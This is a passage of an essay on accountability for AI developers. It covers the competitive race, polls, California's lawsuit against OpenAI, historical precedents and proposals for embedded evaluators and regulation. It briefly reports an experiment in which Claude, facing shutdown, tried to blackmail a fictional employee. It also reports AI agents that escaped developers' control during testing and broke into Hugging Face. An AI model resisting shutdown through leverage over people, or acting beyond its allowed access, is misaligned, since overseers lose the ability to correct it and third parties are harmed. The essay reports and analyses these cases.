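Human cloning is also easier to forbid than AGI, because a country that bans it gives up little money and no military advantage. If American voters approved AGI, people in other countries would still have had no part in the decision. These difficulties count against a single national vote, but they do not show that the companies may decide alone. A legislature could still require approval for particular steps, such as letting AI systems run AI research without human direction.

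### If we don't build it, somebody else will

A developer can reply that it controls far less than the premise supposes, because if it stopped, its rivals would build the same systems, perhaps less carefully, and nobody would be safer. *Pacing the Frontier* accepts part of this, stating that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

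An example with invented figures shows how the pressure works. Two companies are competing for a market worth 10, and each can race or take care. If both make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one races, it takes the whole market. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both take care, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50 to itself. If both take care, each expects a net gain of 5 − 1 = 4. The other results for one company are as follows.

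| | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 4 | −3 |
| Company races | 7 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off by 3 if it races. Both therefore race and have an expected payoff of 0, although each could have had 4 if both had slowed down. This explains why the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together, instead of just asking their employers to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

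The same table could describe two countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of concerns that China would gain an advantage.

Competition weakens the premise about control for any single company, because no one company can decide whether the world gets advanced AI. A company that races because it fears its rivals is also less to blame than one that would race anyway. But it does not follow that nobody would be safer if the company stopped. In the example, a company that races raises the chance of a catastrophe by four percentage points whatever its rival does. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 for everyone else, the company imposes an expected loss of 400 on them to gain 3. Stopping would make nobody safer only if a rival were certain to take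 exactly the same risks in its place. That may be so when several companies are level, but it is much less plausible for a company in the lead, whose progress is one of the reasons the others hurry.

Thompson's objection to such excuses implies that if every company could blame competition, nobody would be responsible for the race. Yet the competitors, together with the governments that could restrain them, control whether it continues. Competition explains at most why a company doesn't slow down, and it doesn't explain why a company would refuse to answer questions. A company that blames competition while lobbying against limits on all competitors can no longer use that excuse.

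### Has the public agreed?

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, among the signers. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in".

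The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, counts 134,015 signatories. That is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and people who sign petitions select themselves, so the number is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Public buy-in is a fairly weak substitute for consent, because a large majority could support superintelligence while many people who would be exposed to it objected. The signers did not define "strong" buy-in or say which country's public would have to agree. Public agreement alone would not end the ban, which would remain until scientists were also satisfied. The statement would, however, shift the burden of persuasion to companies, which would have to wait until the public had agreed, whereas at present they may go ahead unless a government stops them.

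Polls are better evidence than signatures, at least of Americans' views. The institute published its own poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Two independent polls followed, one described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the other in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

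| Poll of American adults | Result |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or want none ever; 5% want it as quickly as possible |
| Labow, September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, about a quarter think the pace is about right, and 8% think it is too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% want companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% want them to slow down |

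The institute campaigns for the policy it was asking about, and it explained the terms to its 2,000 respondents before questioning them, which may have influenced the answers. The independent polls confirm that most Americans are uneasy, but show less support for a ban. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, Americans again wanted to slow development, not stop it. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Opinions about remedies evidently depend a good deal on the question asked.

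The premise is only that the exposed people did not agree, and it is hard to argue that a public in which 5% favour the fastest pace has agreed to a race. These polls do not show that every exposed person has refused, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still be glad to have it.

### Customers and voters

Developers could dispute the premise about consent by answering that people agree when they use the products. This reply is somewhat persuasive when a user ignores a clear warning and then complains about a chatbot's bad advice. It is much less persuasive for the dangers that worry the signers of the two statements, because those mostly do not come from a person's own use. A Hugging Face customer whose data the agents reached may never have opened ChatGPT, and she could not have prevented the attack by avoiding it.

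Cancelling an AI subscription removes the risk of getting bad advice from it, but barely reduces the danger a person faces from an AI system that nobody can control. People can therefore use AI and still wish, without contradiction, that companies had built it more slowly, just as a commuter can drive on a motorway she voted against. Workers whose employers require them to use AI have agreed to even less than people who choose to use it.

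People's use of AI does show that they gain something from it, or at least think they do. This matters for Hansson's test, which asks, among other things, whether the people exposed to a risk benefit. Subscribers also help pay for the next model, so in Young's terms they share some responsibility for what the industry does. But neither point means that a subscription gives a company permission to expose other people to risk.

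A better reply is that elected governments have allowed the companies to proceed. The American government knows what the companies are building and could stop them. Voters chose a president who opposes a slowdown, and they can choose another. A government does not lose its authority whenever a poll shows that most people disagree with it, and few people would want it to.

This argument is stronger than the argument from use, but it proves less than it seems to. Avara's ministry examined an application for the mosquito and could have refused the permit. Congress had not even required AI companies to test their systems, and its failure to act was not necessarily a decision. Trump's opposition to a slowdown is a decision, but voters had many other reasons to support or oppose him. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. The opposition party offers unhappy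 voters no obvious alternative. Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job.

Elections nevertheless give Americans some control over the companies, and so a weak form of collective consent, but they give none to the roughly 96% of people who live in other countries. A foreign government can ban an American chatbot, but it can't keep out the effects of a system that escapes from an American laboratory. The premise that the people affected did not consent therefore still holds for most of those exposed.

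### Who is exposed and who ought to act

The premise about separation concerns both who bears the losses and who has to answer for them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence about part of it. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to weapons, but each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

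Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The median vulnerability rating for AI users and the wider public was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, the experts gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility, and they thought users had at most a moderate share. They gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

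This finding does not show that AI companies escape accountability, because the experts did not rate whether a developer that failed to act would suffer for it. They rated responsibility as a mixture of someone's obligation to act, their ability to act, and their contribution to the harm. That is mostly about who should act, and is closer to Hart's role-responsibility than to having to answer to anyone. Developers even received a 3 or 4 for vulnerability, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations.

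The gap between vulnerability and responsibility is not wrong in itself, since it also exists between patients and surgeons. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where they write that binding standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible people a reason to protect the vulnerable ones. They consider such mechanisms immature or absent for AI and call the result moral hazard. They also fear that developers under competitive pressure will press governments for weaker rules, so that the two groups with the most responsibility fail together. If they are right, the premise about separation is true, but this is their interpretation of the experts' ratings, and the experts did not vote on it.

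The study also bears on the premise about control. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Five of the risks remained above 10% even if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions. These probabilities may well be too high, because some of the experts volunteered for the study and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it. Experienced forecasters also often give lower figures for extreme events. The 18 figures cannot be added together, since one disaster could belong to several categories. But even a 1% chance of a million deaths would satisfy the premise, which requires only that the effects be serious.

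### California's lawsuit

A company can fairly object that it already answers to courts, regulators and customers. The best evidence is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. AI developers are therefore accountable to some extent, because the attorney general can demand information, a court can judge the company's answers, and the company can face consequences for them.

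The case also shows how difficult it is to get answers. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes an allegation that the company answered subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided who is right. If California is right, even a state with subpoena power struggled to find out what had happened, and Hugging Face's customers would have had little hope of doing so themselves.

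Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If other companies had similar lapses and no state sued them, OpenAI has a complaint about unequal treatment. But that would be a reason to question the other companies too, and it would not show that OpenAI took enough care. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Pusateri's statement may even support that claim, because a company can hardly say it did not foresee a danger that its whole industry had identified.

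The size of the penalty is uncertain because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. If it found that both had misled a million people and counted each person as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

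Even if California won completely, part of the premise would still hold. A Hugging Face customer in Kenya might benefit from the result but could not have made Bonta sue, because Bonta answers to California's voters. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, too late to have prevented the test.

Customers are an even less reliable check. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but distrust does not necessarily reduce a company's sales. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses, according to CBS News, and Amodei's repeated warnings about AI had not driven them away. Like the drone company's customers, these businesses have little reason to ask what a product might do to strangers.

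The premise about separation is therefore only partly true of AI companies. They have some accountability, but not in proportion to the risks the experts described, and hardly any to people abroad.

### What a developer would owe

AI companies rarely reject the matching principle outright. Amodei asked for "responsible and thoughtful regulation" in the same interview in which he said that nobody had elected him. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of several companies have since called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The disagreement is mostly about what holding the companies accountable would involve.

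Anthropic does a good deal that no one requires of it. According to CBS News, about 60 of its research teams were looking for dangers, building safeguards or studying economic effects. The company also published an experiment in which its model Claude, faced with being shut down, tried to blackmail a fictional employee. This is useful information, and a company that cared only about its image might have withheld it. But a company that chooses which results to publish can also choose to stop publishing them. People who depend on its honesty are in the position of the slave with a kind master, though their position is far less bad.

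Some secrecy is justified, as with the biologist's method for spreading an edited gene. If a full account of how the agents broke into Hugging Face would help criminals do the same, the company can give it privately to an evaluator who works inside the company but does not answer to it. That risk doesn't justify hiding the number of incidents, because knowing the number wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

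Critics of the companies can be vague about this too. A March 2026 declaration, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, demands that people who wield technological power be "accountable to human values and needs". That wording gives nobody the power to question or dismiss a director, so a company could sincerely believe that it was serving human needs and still refuse to explain itself to anyone. The declaration is more useful where it asks for independent overseers who can understand, forbid and override what a company does, because they would have the power to make the company answer for its actions.

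### The lives that AI might save

A developer could accept all four premises and still deny that anyone should slow it down. Amodei has said that AI could help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. CBS News quotes him on "the compressed 21st century", his phrase for the idea that AI working with the best scientists could fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, thousands of times as many as malaria causes in Avara.

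This reply challenges the second half of the conclusion, that the arrangement ought to change, without disputing the premises. It is a powerful argument against a long delay meant only to make people feel consulted, but a weaker one against a short delay that makes AI safer. Suppose an outside review delays a new system by three months, and 5 million people die as a result. If releasing the system without the review would risk killing all 8 billion people, the review saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay, as long as it lowers that risk by more than about 1 in 1,600. If the system was safe all along and the review found nothing, the delay would still have led to 5 million deaths, and the review's supporters should admit this.

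The argument also depends heavily on which kind of AI the cures require. The *Statement on Superintelligence* anticipates great health benefits from AI tools and calls for a ban only on systems that outperform all humans at nearly everything. If existing kinds of AI can find most of the cures, the ban would lead to far fewer deaths than the argument assumes. It would lead to more if only superintelligence can find them. Nobody yet knows which is true, and the companies that stand to profit are not the best judges.

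People would also disagree about how long to wait even if they all agreed on the facts and cared only about their own lives. Suppose advanced AI would let everyone alive when it arrives live to 160, but building it today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 5%. During those ten years, a 40-year-old has a 3% chance of dying of something else, and an 80-year-old has a 60% chance.

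| Age today | Expected further years if companies build it now | Expected further years if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 108 | 111 |
| 80 | 72 | 34 |

The 40-year-old should prefer to wait, but the 80-year-old should not. A chief executive who goes ahead for the sake of the old and the sick puts their interests before those of the young, and one who waits does the reverse. Calculating expected years of life can't settle whose interests should prevail or give the chief executive the authority to decide. Both groups could reasonably demand an explanation, and giving one usually takes very little time. If California's figures are right, OpenAI kept incidents to itself that it could have published without delaying a cure for anybody.

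## Institutions that would tie power to accountability

Governments and companies can make the premises of control, no consent and separation false by changing the facts they describe. They can spread control over a decision among more people, obtain something close to consent from the people exposed, make decision-makers answer to someone outside, or make them pay for the harm they cause. Liability and compulsory insurance are the main ways to make them pay, but neither works well for a catastrophe that nobody could afford to compensate, so the other remedies matter most in such cases.

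### The scientists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and they largely did.

In February 1975 Berg and two others brought about 150 scientists from around the world to the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether work should resume. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Most participants concluded that work should resume under strict guidelines. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, used their recommendations to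 write guidelines, which the NIH issued in the summer of 1976.

The scientists had voluntarily stopped their work, which decision-makers rarely do. But most of the people judging the experiments worked in the same field as the scientists who wanted to do them, and nobody who lived beside a laboratory could overrule their decisions. The NIH could withdraw funding from a laboratory that broke its guidelines, but it had no such power over researchers it did not fund.

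### The residents of Cambridge

Harvard University planned to build a special facility for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a dispute over the plan and an exposé in a local weekly, the city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflowing audiences. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was a longtime opponent of Harvard, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes his warning that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory.

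At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the moratorium covered only the experiments that the NIH considered more dangerous, which required P3 or P4 containment. A P3 laboratory had air locks, restricted entry and ventilated safety cabinets. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to stop their P3 work, and the council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

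The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, picked eight residents for it: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer, two former city councillors, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral people because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also decided against a board of biologists, since they were the people who disagreed and few of them had an open mind. The board could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval.

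The board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported that both George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, each institution had to, among other things, include laboratory technicians on its biohazard committee and give its workers safety training. Another group of residents, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, then oversaw the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the earlier board advising the committee on how to oversee it.

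| | Asilomar | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the information? | Invited scientists and lawyers, and the press | The board, the council and anyone at the hearings |
| Who judged? | The scientists | Eight residents, then the council |
| What could they do? | Recommend guidelines to the NIH | The council could demand a halt and set conditions by law |
| Whom did they answer to? | One another and their funders | The council answered to Cambridge's voters |

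The halt lasted about seven months and disrupted less research than it might have, because milder experiments continued and Harvard's new facility was still only a plan. It probably prevented no disease, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, though nobody knew this in 1976. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The ordinance evidently did not drive the research away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

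Critics of lay panels are right that experts know more, and the eight residents had to learn from experts for months. Microbiologists are the best judges of how likely a bacterium is to escape from a P3 laboratory, but they have no special authority on whether the neighbours should bear that risk for the sake of Harvard's research. The Cambridge case is good evidence that residents can understand a technical subject. Because the board reached a conclusion that many of the scientists wanted anyway, the case provides little evidence about who would be right if a panel and the experts disagreed.

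The ordinance also gave control only to people within the city. An escaped bacterium could have reached Boston, whose residents had no vote on the ordinance.

### The price of a veto

The council's vote added another body that could block a project. Each additional body makes both bad and good projects more likely to be blocked.

Suppose a reviewing body approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If three such bodies must all agree, and their mistakes are independent, they approve 0.9³ = 73% of the good projects and 0.3³ = 3% of the bad ones. Out of 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, the two extra vetoes stop another 17 good ones and 27 bad ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a typical bad project is similar to the benefit from a typical good one. But if there are 1,000 good projects for every 100 bad ones, the extra vetoes stop 171 good ones and the same 27 bad ones, so they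 are worthwhile only if that harm is more than six times the benefit.

An irreversible release of insects might meet that standard, but a new model of parcel drone would not. This is a reason to reserve multiple vetoes for decisions with grave and lasting effects. Even for those decisions, extra vetoes help little if every body relies on the company's own tests, because the bodies will tend to make the same mistakes. A body with a veto should also have to give its reasons by a deadline and allow an appeal, because the mother in Avara deserves an explanation if the body says no.

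### A technology as an experiment on society

Some effects of a technology appear only when many people use it, however carefully reviewers examine it beforehand. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society and should therefore meet conditions like those for medical experiments on people. He derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being fair.

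Several of the conditions are meant to keep mistakes small. The people in charge should experiment on society only if they have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should increase the scale gradually, monitor the effects, be willing to stop, and avoid making society so dependent on the technology that stopping becomes impossible. Any harm should be reversible, and if it isn't, they should compensate for it. Other conditions partly replace individual consent. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people exposed to it should know about it and be able to influence it or withdraw.

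The mosquito company could have followed much of this. It could have fed edited larvae to the fish in a tank, then released a strain whose edited gene dies out after a few generations, and only then considered a strain that spreads indefinitely. Nobody could withdraw that last strain or reverse any harm it did, so approval from legitimate bodies, including some from Bessin and Corland, would matter more at that step. These steps would have meant several more seasons of malaria. Van de Poel's list does not settle how much delay each condition is worth, so two people could accept all 16 conditions and still disagree about the release.

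In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. But the company alone decided when to release each version, and a gradual release does not protect against accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Do citizens' assemblies change decisions?

A parliament could approve such an experiment, though people vote for its members for many reasons unrelated to the technology. A citizens' assembly is a way to find out what people would think if they had time to study one question. The organisers choose members by lottery so that the assembly roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question and vote on recommendations.

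The best-known success is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion. In 2017 the assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, recommended replacing the constitutional ban and proposed a more liberal law than many politicians had expected. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. Public opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may have influenced the timing and content of the change more than the result.

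Elsewhere, governments and voters have ignored or overruled assemblies. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system, which won 58% in a referendum but needed 60%. When the province voted again in 2009, the system won only 39%. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

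A wider survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more encouraging. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) has information on what happened after 55 such processes. In about three-quarters of them, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. However, organisers are more likely to keep records of their successes, and authorities may prefer to ask citizens about things they already want to do.

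Assemblies therefore sometimes change decisions, but their influence depends largely on what happens if a government ignores them. The Cambridge board was also only advisory, but its advice mattered because the research had already stopped and the universities needed the council's decision before they could properly resume it. An assembly on AI that met while companies kept training models would have much less influence. Whoever wrote its question would also control its agenda, just as a company does when it invites public comments.

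### Inspectors inside AI companies

A vote in advance cannot reveal what a company does afterwards, so someone also has to be able to question the company and impose a sanction. Kun finds an early example in Magna Carta, which King John of England accepted in 1215. The barons were to elect 25 of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress. If he refused, the barons could use force. The arrangement provided for information, judgement and sanction, but the only sanction was war. The pope annulled the charter within months, and a war followed.

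The AI companies' arrangements of late 2026, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, have the opposite weakness, because they provide information but little sanction. Outsiders had usually tested a model just before its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

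Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations, each working on a limited set of questions.

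| Evaluator | Access | Who can publish and who can redact |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
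| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings |

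OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

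The rules on publication matter as much as access. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives the company some control over the most damaging testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's restriction is harder to justify, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

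METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn in this way. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have challenged Anthropic on either point without access.

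The public still has to take much of this on trust. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact anything that was not public. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing its methods could speed up a race that worries many people. But it justifies showing the evidence privately to a public body instead of publishing it, and no such body was involved.

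### Whom the inspectors answer to

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, mainly on the grounds that METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and although it refuses cash from the companies, it accepts free use of their models. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also send METR's staff away, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

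SE Gyges, writing in September before Anthropic published its terms, goes too far in suggesting that METR's role looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR's November findings were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Gyges is right about authority. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR was not claiming to provide meaningful oversight or accountability.

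METR's inspectors answer to METR's managers, and indirectly to its donors. The people affected did not appoint the inspectors, and cannot tell them what to investigate or replace them if they do it badly. At OpenAI, evaluators can take disputes over access or redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. That committee can delay a release, but it is part of the foundation that controls the company.

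These arrangements therefore partly meet the tests for information and judgement, but they give nobody outside the companies the power to impose a sanction. They are still useful to people who already have that power. California's attorney general could use an inspector's report in court, and an insurer could use it to set a premium. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of accountability.

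### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

A law could supply the missing sanction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. His November outline would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this wait a "speed limit" and notes that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

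This is much stronger than the voluntary arrangements by the test of information, judgement and sanction. A developer could not send the inspectors away, and officials who answer to an elected government could stop the developer before it did harm. Exposed people in the United States would have some control over those officials through their votes.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline has been received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. If complying with a law costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion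 spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half.

Critics of the industry have a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

This is a good reason not to let Amodei write the law, but it does not show that his proposals are bad. Their effects on competitors depend on details that Congress can choose, such as exempting small developers whose models are far from dangerous. The waiting period would also apply first to whichever company was ahead. Its rivals would also have to wait when they reached the same point, so the leader might keep its place, but it would lose the chance to extend its lead by using each model to build the next one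 sooner.

Regulators can also grow too close to an industry after a good law has passed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the bomb tests in Nevada, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. An AI regulator could similarly have no role in promoting AI, and it could bar its inspectors from joining AI developers for some years after they leave. That restriction would make it harder to recruit people who understand the systems, because developers pay much more.

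### People outside the country

No American regulator would answer to the people of Kenya or Corland. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement instead. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a separate British law on AI.

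Disclosure would provide information, and independent checks might provide judgement, depending on who appoints the checkers. None of the four subjects is a sanction. A government that broke the agreement might lose other governments' goodwill, but a company might lose nothing unless its own government acted. The inspectors would also answer to governments, most of which are not G20 members in their own right. Kenya, for example, takes part only through the African Union.

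Keohane argues that global democracy would need both a political structure that settles who may take part and a public with a sense of common destiny, and that the world has neither. So he recommends the smaller aim of limiting abuses of power. International institutions can help by making governments question one another regularly, though he thinks extremely powerful states can usually refuse to answer. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are the states most able to refuse.

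A treaty can still give foreigners a hearing. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that may seriously damage a neighbour's environment must notify the neighbour and let the neighbour's public comment on the same terms as its own. If Avara and Corland had a similar treaty that covered edited insects, the ministry would have had to hear the fishermen before granting the permit, though not to agree with them. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had not properly consulted other countries about a new nuclear plant, Hinkley Point C, and Britain consulted them afterwards but went on building.

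### When the government holds the power

A government that can stop every advanced AI project could also misuse that power. It might refuse licences to companies that criticise it, or forbid private systems while building stronger ones for its own police and army. Keohane quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar: "no liberal ever forgets that governments are coercive". People who fear domination by a few companies have at least as much reason to fear one government with the same technology, since it can also imprison them.

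Limiting what officials can do would address this danger better than leaving the power with the companies, because a government can buy the companies' systems or take control of them. A law can let officials stop a project without giving them the more dangerous powers to direct it or take it over. One agency could issue licences, another could inspect, and a court could hear appeals. The law could also expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it, which would force officials to justify their powers regularly. These safeguards slow decisions and cost money, and a determined government might get round them.

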